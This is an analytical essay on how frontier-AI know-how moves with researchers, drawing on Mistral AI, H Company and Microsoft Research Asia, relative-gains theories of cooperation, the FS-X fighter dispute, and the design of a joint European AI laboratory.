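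Returnees who have worked on frontier models are the most likely to bring home specific know-how. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, has left to become Tencent's chief AI scientist. Like the chip engineers who moved to Korea and Taiwan, he had been an ordinary employee, not a secondee from a rival.

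## National AI companies founded by former staff of foreign laboratories

Some researchers leave a foreign laboratory to start a company in their own country. Mistral AI is the best-known European example. Three French researchers who had worked for American companies founded it in Paris in April 2023 and put that experience to use in its first model, released that September.

### From Meta and DeepMind to Mistral

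Arthur Mensch had spent nearly three years at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He was a lead author on its Chinchilla work, according to Mistral AI's 2023 fundraising memo, later published as *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024). That work showed that, for a fixed amount of computing, a smaller model trained on more text could beat a larger one. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had been at Meta since 2014, first as interns and then as doctoral students and researchers, according to Contrary Research. Both were among the 14 people who wrote *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama language models.

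The three founders of Mistral AI worked for foreign companies, but sources differ on where. Kim, in *Careers at Mistral AI*, says they came from the Paris offices of DeepMind and Meta. Mensch, in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, recalls all three living and working in Silicon Valley. If Kim is right, they learned much of what they knew about American methods without leaving France.

Mistral hired its first employee on 5 June 2023 and closed a €105 million funding round eight days later, before it had a product. It released Mistral 7B on 27 September, 16 weeks after that first hire and about five months after its founding. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the model, has 18 authors, four of whom had also written the Llama paper. The company told Smith (*‘The economics of trading equity for compute are not great’*, 2023) that the model had taken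 about 200,000 hours of chip time. At rental prices then, that cost $400,000 to $500,000, well under one per cent of what Mistral had raised.

Mistral's model had only 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it beat Meta's new 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on every test that Jiang and colleagues ran. It scored 52.2 per cent on school mathematics problems, against 34.3 for Meta's model, but led by only 0.3 points on trivia questions. People comparing the two models' chat versions preferred Mistral's answers 5,020 times and Meta's 4,143 times. Size comparisons in the same paper suggest that Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, was still stronger.

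The comparison with DeepMind is less direct. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) points out that two years earlier, the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Mistral passed that mark with a model a fortieth of the size, but it was comparing itself with old DeepMind models.

In December, eight months after its founding, Mistral released a larger model called Mixtral. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in French, German, Spanish and Italian. Mistral had chosen to train Mixtral on more non-English text than its first model, so its lead in these languages partly reflected a difference in priorities.

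### Know-how, published methods, money and politics

Mistral's founders told investors that their know-how would make training 10 to 100 times more efficient than "public methods", which included those in the Llama paper that two of the founders had just helped to write. Jiang and colleagues later estimated that Mistral 7B matched a Llama 2 model more than three times its size on reasoning tests, and one 1.9 times its size on knowledge tests. These figures compare model size rather than training cost, so they don't refute the founders' claim, but they make a 100-fold advantage hard to believe.

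Much of what Mistral used was public. Touvron and colleagues had published the sources of Llama's training text, the percentage drawn from each, and the main training settings. Jiang and colleagues made two main changes to Llama's design, both taken from published papers. They trained the chat version on public data and reported using no "training tricks".

The founders said almost nothing, however, about the text they trained the main model on or how they filtered it. Mensch told Smith that the team had put a lot of effort "into the data side", and the company says it built its data-processing system from scratch in three months. The founders' experience probably helped most with this work. In Collins's terms, this was relational knowledge, which they chose to keep to themselves.

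The best test of whether the founders' know-how mattered would be to compare their company with one that had the same papers and similar money but nobody who had worked on Llama or Chinchilla. Without such a company, the main evidence is speed. People who had never trained a large language model probably could not have hired a team, built the tools and overtaken a Meta model in 16 weeks.

Know-how also helped Mistral's founders indirectly, by persuading investors. *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023) reports that one investor backed them in large part because few people had their experience. Investors were relying on the founders' record at Meta and DeepMind before anyone knew whether they could repeat it elsewhere. Equally able researchers from a less famous laboratory might not have got the money.

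The money gave Mistral access to chips. In *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, an advertisement published by CoreWeave, Lacroix says that Mistral would have lost "at least a few months" without the chips it rented from CoreWeave. The advertisement also quotes him as saying that CoreWeave had supplied all the computing for Mistral's models, but Jiang and colleagues thank the operators of Leonardo, a public European supercomputer, for resources as well.

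Mistral had French political support from the start. The memo lists Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, in the founding team, and *Mistral AI* (Baker, 2023) names Bpifrance, the state investment bank, among the first investors. But an American venture capital firm, Lightspeed, led the round, and political support could not have raised the model's test scores. It may have mattered more later, when Mistral was looking for customers. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* lists the French defence ministry among the organisations the company works with.

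### Where Mistral stands after Large 4

Mistral has since grown to more than 1,000 employees. In September 2026 it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of over €21 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). In October it released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, first as a preview and then as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Training took about two months on 4,000 chips in Mistral's own data centres, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). That is nearly 30 times the chip time used to train the first model, and the chips were newer.

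In independent tests, the preview of Mistral Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) lists four Chinese companies with better open models. The finished version scored 26 on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, placing tenth of 23 models in a comparison described in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). An AI-written news report, *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (Le Fil IA, 2026), puts the preview level with Muse Spark Open, an open model from the founders' former employer Meta, and far below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

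Large 4 does better at programming. It scored 41 per cent on one test of coding agents, about the same as the best Chinese open model but below the 60.9 per cent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

In their memo, the founders promised "the best technology within 4 years", that is, by the spring of 2027, which Mistral now looks very unlikely to achieve. One likely reason is limited computing power. A Mistral executive told Nolan that the company's 10-megawatt cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Another likely reason is that the founders' inside knowledge of Meta and DeepMind dates from 2023 and has presumably lost much of its value. Both could help explain why Mistral started fast and then fell behind the leaders, but the public record does not show which mattered more.

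### H Company, with more money and more DeepMind staff

H Company, another Paris start-up, began a year later and seemed to have better prospects. Four of its five founders had worked at DeepMind, and its first round raised nearly twice as much as Mistral's. *French AI Startup H Raises $220M Seed Round* (Dillet, 2024) and Data Phoenix described the team when the company started.

| | Mistral | H Company |
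|---|---|---|
| Founders' earlier work | Llama, Chinchilla | Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, game theory, Google's Gemini models |
| First funding round | €105 million (about $113 million), June 2023 | $220 million, May 2024 |
| Early team | 18 authors on the first paper | 25 engineers |
| From funding to first release | Three and a half months | Six months, for testing |
| Founders | All three still leading it in 2026 | At least four of five gone by June 2025 |

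Three of the DeepMind founders left H within three months of the funding announcement, before the company had released anything. Sifted's *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H* (2024) reported that the company blamed "operational differences". In November 2024, H opened testing of its first product, an AI agent that could carry out tasks on websites. Fortune (2024) noted that the agent outperformed others in H's own tests, so the departures had not stopped the technical work.

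The following June the chief executive, Charles Kantor, left as well. According to sources cited by BeBeez, he had wanted to raise money on the scale of a billion euros for computing infrastructure, and the board thought it was the wrong time.

H's troubles show that experience at DeepMind and the trust of rich investors were not enough, even in the same city as Mistral. Mistral's founders had also known each other for ten years and had recently built the kind of model their company would make, whereas only one of H's founders, Laurent Sifre, seems to have worked on Google's language models. Hymans blamed bad management for the slow progress of many weapons programmes, and H's early trouble likewise seems to have had more to do with how its leaders worked together than with what they knew. But these are only two companies, and H was trying to build a different product in a market that had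 become more crowded.

### How a founder differs from a secondee

Founders have much more to gain than secondees. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI* puts Mistral's value at €240 million in June 2023, so its value rose almost ninetyfold in a little over three years, and the founders owned part of the company. A secondee who does equally good work at home can usually hope for a promotion or a bonus, the rewards Spencer recommended to SEMATECH's members.

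Founders can also choose whom to work with. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reports that Mistral recruited five authors of the original Llama paper. Together they could bring some of the laboratory's collective knowledge with them. Meta could do little to stop them. *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that Meta had lost 11 of the paper's 14 authors by May 2025. A secondee, by contrast, returns to colleagues the home programme chose, and the host may have promised not to hire anyone on loan, as SEMATECH did.

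Founders cannot legally copy a former employer's code, data or confidential documents, but European trade-secrets law lets them use skills and experience they gained honestly at work. These restrictions may be one reason Mistral stressed that it had built its tools from scratch. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, because remembering which ways of filtering text failed at Meta could count as both experience and a secret. A secondee's position depends more on the partners' agreement, which may let the home programme use the shared results openly.

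Lample and Lacroix had also spent about nine years at Meta, three times as long as the secondment imagined at the start, so Mistral's 16 weeks are closer to the best case for a home programme than to what it should expect from an ordinary returnee.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Know-how spread from Microsoft Research Asia much more slowly and to many more organisations. *Microsoft debates what to do with AI lab in China* (Weise, 2024) reports that Microsoft opened the laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and hired hundreds of researchers, who did important early work on speech and image recognition. The laboratory's staff were ordinary employees, and most could learn how an American company did research without leaving China, just as Chinese engineers had learned from Soviet experts in their own steel plants.

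By 2016 more than 500 former staff of Microsoft Research Asia were working at large Chinese technology companies, according to the journalist Wang Jingjing (2016). They included the presidents of Baidu and Xiaomi, the chief executive of the software company Kingsoft and the engineer known as the father of Alibaba's cloud computing business.

These careers are good evidence that the laboratory's alumni became influential, but weaker evidence that the laboratory was the reason. Microsoft chose from the best computer scientists in China, many of whom would have done well anywhere. They also had other places to learn from foreigners. The Abacus cites Chinese government figures that multinational companies had fewer than 20 research institutes in China before 1997 and 750 by 2005. Nobody seems to have compared the alumni with equally good graduates who went straight to Chinese companies. The strongest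 evidence of the laboratory's effect is probably its research, such as Kaiming He's work on very deep networks, but developers everywhere gained from that.

In 2023 Microsoft began seeking visas to move some of the laboratory's best AI researchers to Vancouver. JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says the plan could affect 20 to 40 people. Senior executives had also been discussing whether to close or move the laboratory. Sumability's *Microsoft Weighs Closing Beijing AI Lab Amid China Hacking Fears*, an automated news summary, says they worried that Chinese hackers might break in or that researchers might leave for Chinese companies. It adds that Bill Gates and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the laboratory, and that Microsoft had blocked the laboratory's staff from certain projects.

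IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War* reports that Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, denied there had been any "discussion or advocacy" to close Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Microsoft closed a separate, smaller AI laboratory in Shanghai in early 2025, but Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* still lists Beijing among its sites, now alongside Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. Closing the Beijing laboratory would have protected knowledge its staff had not yet acquired, but it would also have put hundreds of experienced researchers on the Chinese job market at once, and many would probably have joined the companies that Microsoft was worried about.

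## Why states refuse to send or admit researchers

Microsoft kept its Beijing laboratory open even though its executives worried that researchers there might leave for Chinese rivals. Governments with similar worries have sometimes refused to cooperate at all, giving up benefits because a rival stood to gain more. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), by the political scientist Joseph Grieco, offers a theory of such refusals. Grieco argued that because no higher authority protects states from each other, a state has to worry about what its partner might later do with a larger share of the benefits. He was answering scholars who thought states could often cooperate as long as each of them gained.

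### Grieco's formula

Grieco's idea fits in one line:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from cooperating, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state objects to the difference between the two gains. U is the overall value of cooperating, and the state refuses if U is negative.

Grieco thought k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its partner's gains and its own, was always above zero, even between allies. According to *Partners and rivals* (Tucker, 1991), he expected k to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, the matter concerns security, the state's own power is already declining, or the gains convert easily into new capabilities in the same field or others. Research skill often converts easily. For example, Chinese physicists came home from Dubna and joined their country's bomb programme.

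Suppose a leading state and a follower join a laboratory, and the leader gains 2 months of progress at home while the follower gains 6. Let U be the value a state places on joining, and k the weight it gives to the gap between its partner's gain and its own. For the leader, U = 2 − 4k, so it refuses once k exceeds 0.5. For the follower, U = 6 + 4k, which is always positive, so only the leader would refuse on these grounds.

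Now suppose the follower would have gained 4 of its 6 months anyway, by reading published papers or hiring a foreign specialist. The secondment then adds 2 months to each side, so the gap between their gains disappears, U is 2 for any value of k, and the leader has no reason to object. A leader that attributes all of its rival's progress to the laboratory will therefore turn down arrangements that would not have weakened its relative position. But the 4-month figure is an estimate, and a government that is already nervous will probably make it too low.

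Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, similarly objects that Grieco ignores what happens to a state that stays out. A state facing destruction will accept an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. The point can also count against cooperation, because a state may gain more from a project than its partner does and still be better off staying out.

Lieshout also noticed that the formula is more lenient than Grieco's summary of it, that a state will refuse if it expects its partner to gain more. If a state expects to gain 25 units and its partner to gain 60, the summary implies refusal. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state should just about accept. The theory predicts little until somebody estimates k, and the obvious way to do that is to look at which offers states have refused.

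### The cost of lending good people

The example so far leaves out the work that secondees would have done at home. The table adds this loss for the leader only, on the assumption that the follower's figure already allows for its own absent staff.

| Assumption | Leader gains | Follower gains | Leader refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory gets credit for everything | 2 months | 6 months | k is above 0.5 |
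| The follower would have gained 4 months anyway | 2 months | 2 months | Never |
| As above, and the leader loses 1 month of work at home | 1 month | 2 months | k is above 1 |
| As above, but the leader loses 2 months | 0 months | 2 months | k is above 0 |

If the leader loses more than 2 months, it should refuse even if it does not care about its rival. The loss is larger if the secondees never come back, which is one reason chip companies were reluctant to lend their best engineers.

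A leader may find it harder to send experts than to admit learners. It can choose which rooms learners enter in its own laboratory, as General Groves did with the British, but it loses most of that control when it sends an expert to a laboratory that several states run. It can tell the expert to say little, but an expert who will not answer questions is not much use to a joint project. The leader's experts probably also have the least to learn, so V is small, while W grows with every colleague they teach. The leader's natural compromise is to send people who are competent but not its best.

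### More rivals, or less danger of war

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern about relative gains can stop two rivals from cooperating, but argued that it matters much less when more than two states are involved. A state that refuses a partner also gives up the chance to get ahead of everyone else. Suppose the first example included a third state that stays outside the laboratory and gains nothing. If the leader compares itself with the average of its two rivals, that average is 3 months and the gap is only 1 month. The leader now refuses only if k is above 2, four times the earlier threshold.

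This simplified version works because the leader is equally concerned about both rivals. If it is concerned about only one, the third state makes no difference. Snidal accepted that relative gains might still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument, and Snidal responds with a further proof that does not use them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, still thought the usual analysis relied on two inaccurate assumptions.

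Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) examines why a state would mind a partner gaining more. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains, but they may be able to use force. A partner's larger gain is dangerous if the partner could later use it to win a war or make a threat. If the losses from fighting would outweigh the benefits, the larger gain does no harm and the two can cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, concludes from Powell's work that concern about relative gains should be explained rather than assumed.

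*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) uses an economic model to examine when a technologically leading country would share a technology that has both civilian and military uses. After the leader decides, it and the other country each divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. If peace holds, each keeps what it has made. If not, they fight over the total. Sharing increases the total but leads both countries to arm more heavily. When peace is insecure and the other country is far behind, the leader can lose more from the extra arming than it gains from the larger total.

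The model also predicts that a leader is more likely to refuse a country with weak absorptive capacity. This is surprising, since such a country can use less of what it learns. It seems to be because a country far behind puts much of any improvement into weapons, and a country that absorbs only part of the technology stays far behind.

Camacho and colleagues tested these predictions on patents that inventors filed abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Fewer patents went from leaders to laggards when the model predicts refusal. But companies tend to patent where they expect to sell, and patents are public, so this is weak evidence about governments' willingness to exchange people.

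### Tucker's partners and rivals

Jonathan Tucker studied companies and states that develop technology together while competing. He argued that the stronger partner does best when the other is moderately weaker, because a very weak partner contributes little and a nearly equal one may soon overtake it.

His formula for the stronger partner's net benefit is y = bx − ae^x, with the letters changed to avoid confusion with Grieco's k. Here x is the weaker partner's capability as a fraction of the stronger one's, b is the benefit from a more capable partner, and a is the stronger partner's sensitivity to losing its lead. With b = 2 and a = 1, y is about −0.8 when the weaker partner has a fifth of the stronger one's capability, −0.6 when it has seven tenths, and −0.7 when the two are equal.

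All three values are negative. Whenever the formula's best partner is less capable than the stronger side, the stronger side loses a little even with that partner. This fits Tucker's second principle, that the weaker side must compensate the stronger one with a payment or better terms. The numbers should not be taken too literally, because Tucker rated capability from 1 to 5 and divided one rating by the other, although a rating of 4 does not mean twice the capability of a 2.

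Tucker compared two Franco-German aircraft projects, one between moderately unequal partners and the other between near equals. The first produced the Alpha Jet, a trainer. France left the second, a joint European fighter, in 1985. The outcomes fit the model, but there are only two cases, and France also wanted a different kind of fighter from its partners.

### Congress and the FS-X fighter

In 1985 Japan was planning to develop its own fighter, the FS-X. American officials pressed it to modify the F-16 instead, in partnership with the plane's American manufacturer, General Dynamics, and the two governments signed an agreement in November 1988. Japan was to pay for all the development and give American companies about 40 per cent of the work. It also had to hand back, free of charge, any technology it derived from the F-16. These terms are an example of the compensation Tucker had in mind.

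Congress nearly stopped the FS-X fighter project. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history of the project for the research organisation RAND, attributes the opposition mainly to a fear that F-16 technology would help Japan to build airliners, and that American aircraft makers would then suffer as American car and electronics makers had. Members of Congress were also worried about jobs and the trade deficit. President Bush vetoed the conditions that Congress tried to impose, and development finally began in April 1990.

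The Pentagon instead feared that a Japan able to build its own fighters might follow a more independent defence policy. It therefore compared the joint aircraft with the all-Japanese fighter it expected Japan to build otherwise, while critics in Congress tended to compare it with transferring nothing. This was the same disagreement as in the worked example, about how much the follower would have gained anyway.

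The United States limited the data it released, partly for national security and partly to protect its own industry (GAO 1990), and was especially careful with sensitive software code (GAO 1989). Japan decided to write its own flight-control software. By 1995 the first flight was about two years late, and American officials considered this software the only serious technical obstacle left. The restrictions probably delayed Japan, but they also gave its engineers practice they would not have had with the American code. Lorell concludes that attempts to limit the transfer encouraged Japan to develop more of the aircraft itself, and the result was almost a new fighter.

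GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that Japanese engineers worked through every stage from the first concept to a finished design, and learned to make an aircraft's many systems work together. American officials called this skill an art that people learn only through costly trial and error. One air force official thought the whole experience was worth more to Japan than any particular technology. The Defense Department objected that GAO had exaggerated the American contribution. GAO replied that, according to several experts, Japan would have needed considerable time and money to acquire the same technology any other way.

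The Americans gained less from the exchange. General Dynamics and Mitsubishi agreed to swap engineers working on the wing, which Mitsubishi made from carbon-fibre parts hardened together in one piece. In 1992 GAO found that General Dynamics had good access to this technology and admired the Japanese production methods. Lockheed, which took over the work, received thousands of documents and built wing sections successfully. Three years later it still lacked some of the information it needed to use the method on other aircraft.

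The Pentagon also sent technical teams to Japan, but hardly anyone at home had the time or money to study what they brought back. Officials said some American engineers were sceptical of any advanced technology from abroad. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) reported that the Americans generally considered the wing and the Japanese radar too expensive to produce, though Lockheed Martin was using some of the tooling techniques in another programme. Weak absorptive capacity, usually a problem for technological followers, limited what the United States gained as the leader.

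Japan was also guarded. It tried to have 12 technologies reclassified as its own so that it would not have to give them away, and it withheld information on them while the two governments argued. Its companies worried that the Pentagon would pass their secrets to American competitors.

Congress seems to have worried about the wrong project. Lorell thinks the critics "grossly overestimated" what Japan could learn about airliners from working on a fighter. GAO took the risk more seriously, but also reported officials' view that Japan was learning more of commercial use from Boeing. About 200 Japanese engineers trained and worked in Boeing's American design offices for roughly two years during the development of the 777 airliner. Even then, Japan did not become the competitor Congress expected, and Mitsubishi gave up its own regional jet in 2023 without having delivered one.

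Commercial spillover was the main fear in the FS-X dispute. Fears of spying and defection played little part, although a Toshiba subsidiary's illegal sale of machine tools to the Soviet Union had already made Congress angry with Japan. If Powell's theory covers only military threats, it does not explain the dispute well, because nobody in Washington expected a war with Japan.

### Chinese scientists at American national laboratories

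War with China is a more realistic worry, and what researchers learn at Los Alamos may have military uses. *The Los Alamos Club*, a 2022 report by the American intelligence company Strider Technologies, counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at the laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese government talent programmes, which offer money and posts to scientists working abroad. Strider linked the returnees to Chinese research on hypersonic flight, warheads and quieter submarines.

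The total is small, at fewer than five people a year from a laboratory that employs thousands. The 147 who were not permanent staff had mostly been visitors or postdoctoral researchers, who typically do unclassified work that they can publish. The count also leaves out Chinese scientists who stayed in the United States, so it cannot show whether the country gained or lost overall. Strider sells information about this kind of risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding it. Like the studies of DeepSeek's staff, the report traces people's careers and not what they learned. The 15 permanent staff are more worrying, because they had years to absorb how the laboratory worked and at least one had held a high security clearance.

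Most of this movement was apparently legal. Spillover, in which a physicist takes home experience of open research, is a different problem from a spy copying secret files or an employee hiding a second job. In 2020 a court sentenced a former Los Alamos scientist to five years' probation for lying about his involvement with a Chinese talent programme. Some American officials also worry about political pressure, because a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and a scientist with family in China may find it hard to refuse.

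American rules first addressed the divided loyalties created by hidden second jobs, and later restricted access by citizenship. In 2019 the Energy Department, which owns the national laboratories, barred laboratory staff of any nationality from talent programmes run by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In December 2024 Congress passed a ban, effective from April 2025, on citizens of those four countries entering the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, without a waiver from the department. As passed, the ban did not cover laboratories such as Argonne that mainly do open science, though some senators proposed in 2025 to extend it to them.

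The restriction Congress passed in 2024 covers the knowledge that a rival could most easily turn into a threat, as Grieco and Powell would expect. But fear of spying alone might also explain it. Extending the restriction to open laboratories would be better evidence of a fear of spillover, because those laboratories have fewer secrets to steal. It would also do the United States more harm, because the country would lose the work of researchers who would otherwise have stayed.

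### China's limits on travel by AI researchers

China has similar fears about sending its own people abroad. Early in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Semafor's later report of restrictions at Alibaba and DeepSeek suggests that the practice continued and spread. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and it is not clear how many people the restrictions affect.

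According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. China sees a precedent for such a detention in the case of Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the technology company Huawei. Canada arrested her at American request in 2018, and she did not return to China until 2021. Officials may also have worried that foreign companies would hire the researchers, in which case China would lose their future work as well as its secrets.

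The three fears would lead to different rules. A government worried about detention would keep prominent executives away from the United States and countries that might extradite them, but could let ordinary engineers travel. A government worried about spillover would restrict anyone with valuable know-how, wherever they were going, and question them when they returned. A government worried about defection would hold passports and object most to long stays. The early advice about the United States best fits the fear of detention, the reports to officials suggest concern about spillover, and holding passports fits both spillover and defection. Beijing probably has all three fears, and the published reports do not show which matters most.

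Spillover is a concern even at a company as open as DeepSeek, because a foreign competitor could learn about its unpublished failures from an engineer over dinner at a conference.

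## What staff could take home from a joint frontier AI laboratory

On 2 December 2026, seven European countries and the European Commission launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Its members are allies and want its science to be open, so they are unlikely to hold staff passports. They will still have to decide whom to send and what those people may do afterwards with what they learned there.

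Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, lists the EFAI laboratory's founding countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI will start with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chip company AMD. The countries also plan to supply 100 million hours of chip time a year, which equals about 11,400 chips running continuously and is enough for 36 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

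EFAI's founders want to "help anchor AI-talent in Europe". *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes what seems to be an earlier version of the plan, which also aimed to help staff start companies. By these standards, EFAI succeeds when a researcher leaves to found a company in Warsaw, but fails if that researcher leaves for California instead.

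### Returning staff in the proposals

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, treat returning staff purely as a benefit. They argue that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, helps all its members because researchers work there temporarily and then return to their own institutions and companies. They list this among six reasons for CERN's success and want a "CERN for AI" to work the same way, but they don't estimate how much the returnees have contributed. CERN, like Dubna, is also an easy case because its members have little to fear from each other's particle physics.

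The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published two detailed designs for such a laboratory. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) expect members to gain when scientists and engineers "bring techniques back to their home institutions", but they also warn against sensitive technology reaching geopolitical competitors.

In Petropoulos and colleagues' proposal, whether a returning researcher is a benefit or a leak depends largely on the researcher's home country. Full members would have access to the most sensitive work. They would be EU and closely associated countries, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. Partial members could join only less sensitive projects. The laboratory could expel a member for transferring technology without permission. That rule would be easy to apply to stolen files but hard to enforce when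 an engineer simply remembers a technique, particularly if the engineer's government had joined to get such techniques.

*CERN for AI*, the think tank's earlier design by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, provides for 3,000 staff at one main site, at an average cost of €500,000 each a year, and 200,000 advanced processors with two AI chips in each. EFAI's promised chip time is equivalent to about 3 per cent of that number of chips. Staff on sensitive projects would face occasional integrity tests and a programme to detect insiders who pass on secrets.

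Another proposal would bring know-how from American companies into the joint laboratory. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want mid-sized economies to "call home" leading researchers. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This count is generous, since it includes a Canadian who settled in California 20 years ago and an American who works in London. Ten of the 100 Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had returned to China, so a joint laboratory should probably not expect most of the 87 to move.

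A joint laboratory will need some staff who already have frontier skills, because secondees can learn those skills only from them. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that middle powers are not set up to compete at the frontier, and that even rich companies close to it are struggling. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a more modest goal for such countries, which is to keep enough capacity of their own to choose between American and Chinese systems. A laboratory with that goal could still teach its staff a great deal, but its member countries would have less reason to worry about what staff took home.

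Proposals for a closed laboratory take the opposite view to Hoos and Irgens on returning staff. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) discuss a joint international laboratory as a response to the dangers of highly advanced AI. The best-known version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be highly secure, and its members would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else, so a researcher who went home would have no lawful programme to join. Former staff would be especially useful to a government that wanted to break the ban, so anyone who left could become a security risk.

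### Five kinds of frontier know-how

Training a frontier model takes several skills, and a returnee could use some of them at home much more easily than others.

A laboratory has more ideas than chips to test them, so researchers must choose which experiments to run. They usually try a change on a small model first. The code and results show what they tried, but often leave out ideas that an experienced colleague rejected in conversation. A returnee can write down many of these dead ends within weeks. Teaching colleagues to judge which ideas deserve a test takes longer. A home programme can benefit with relatively few chips. With 256 of the type DeepSeek used, it could do a training run a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3's in four and a half days.

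Researchers also have to decide what text to train on, how to filter it and how much to take from each source. The final recipe is explicit knowledge and fits in a few files, but these may not explain why the team chose one filter over another, which a home programme needs to know if it works in a different language. Abecassis and colleagues note that most training data is public but that companies usually own the expensive part, the data labelled by experts. A secondee cannot legally take that data home unless the partners have agreed to share it.

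Scaling up is harder because the best recipe for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Suppose a team measures how much avoidable error each recipe leaves. Recipe A leaves 1.00 in a small run, and each tenfold increase in computing cuts this by 10 per cent. Recipe B leaves 1.05, but each tenfold increase cuts it by 13 per cent. After n such increases, the errors are:

A: 0.90ⁿ

B: 1.05 × 0.87ⁿ

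With ten times the computing, A is still slightly ahead, at 0.90 against 0.91. With a hundred times as much, B leads at 0.79 against 0.81, and with a thousand times as much, it leads at 0.69 against 0.73. A team that picks the winner of the small runs will choose the wrong recipe. It can instead fit a curve to runs of several sizes, and the software for this is easy to copy, but small random differences between runs can hide which curve is steeper. People who have seen earlier predictions fail can better judge when to trust the curve.

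Large runs also go wrong in ways that small ones do not. The model's error may suddenly jump after weeks of steady progress, and engineers have to work out whether the cause is bad data, a faulty chip or a poor setting. They can wait for the model to recover, or restart training from a saved copy. On 2,000 chips, each day of waiting uses 48,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $100,000 at the prices Mistral paid for its first model. Engineers do record some of this experience. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training a model called OPT, including the crashes and restarts. A logbook helps someone who meets the same fault, but it is less useful for a fault that nobody has recorded.

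Finally, running the computing cluster means replacing failed parts, managing the network and dividing the work among thousands of chips. Juijn and colleagues think so few people have built and run clusters of this size that the head of infrastructure would probably have to come from a large technology company. Researchers may learn little of this work on a secondment, just as British physicists brought few production skills home from Los Alamos. For its members to learn this work, a joint laboratory would have to accept technicians as secondees too.

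Nobody seems to have measured how much of each skill has been written down, so the middle columns are rough judgements based on how the work is done.

| Skill | In code and records | In people | Computing power needed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | About half: what the team tried and found | About half: what to try next, and what to ignore | Hundreds of chips |
| Mixing data | Most of it | Reasons for the choices, and how to adapt them | Ordinary computers for filtering, hundreds of chips for tests |
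| Scaling up | About half: the measurements and fitted curves | About half: when to trust a prediction | Hundreds of chips to predict, thousands to carry it out |
| Diagnosing large runs | Less than half: logs of earlier faults | More than half | Thousands of chips |
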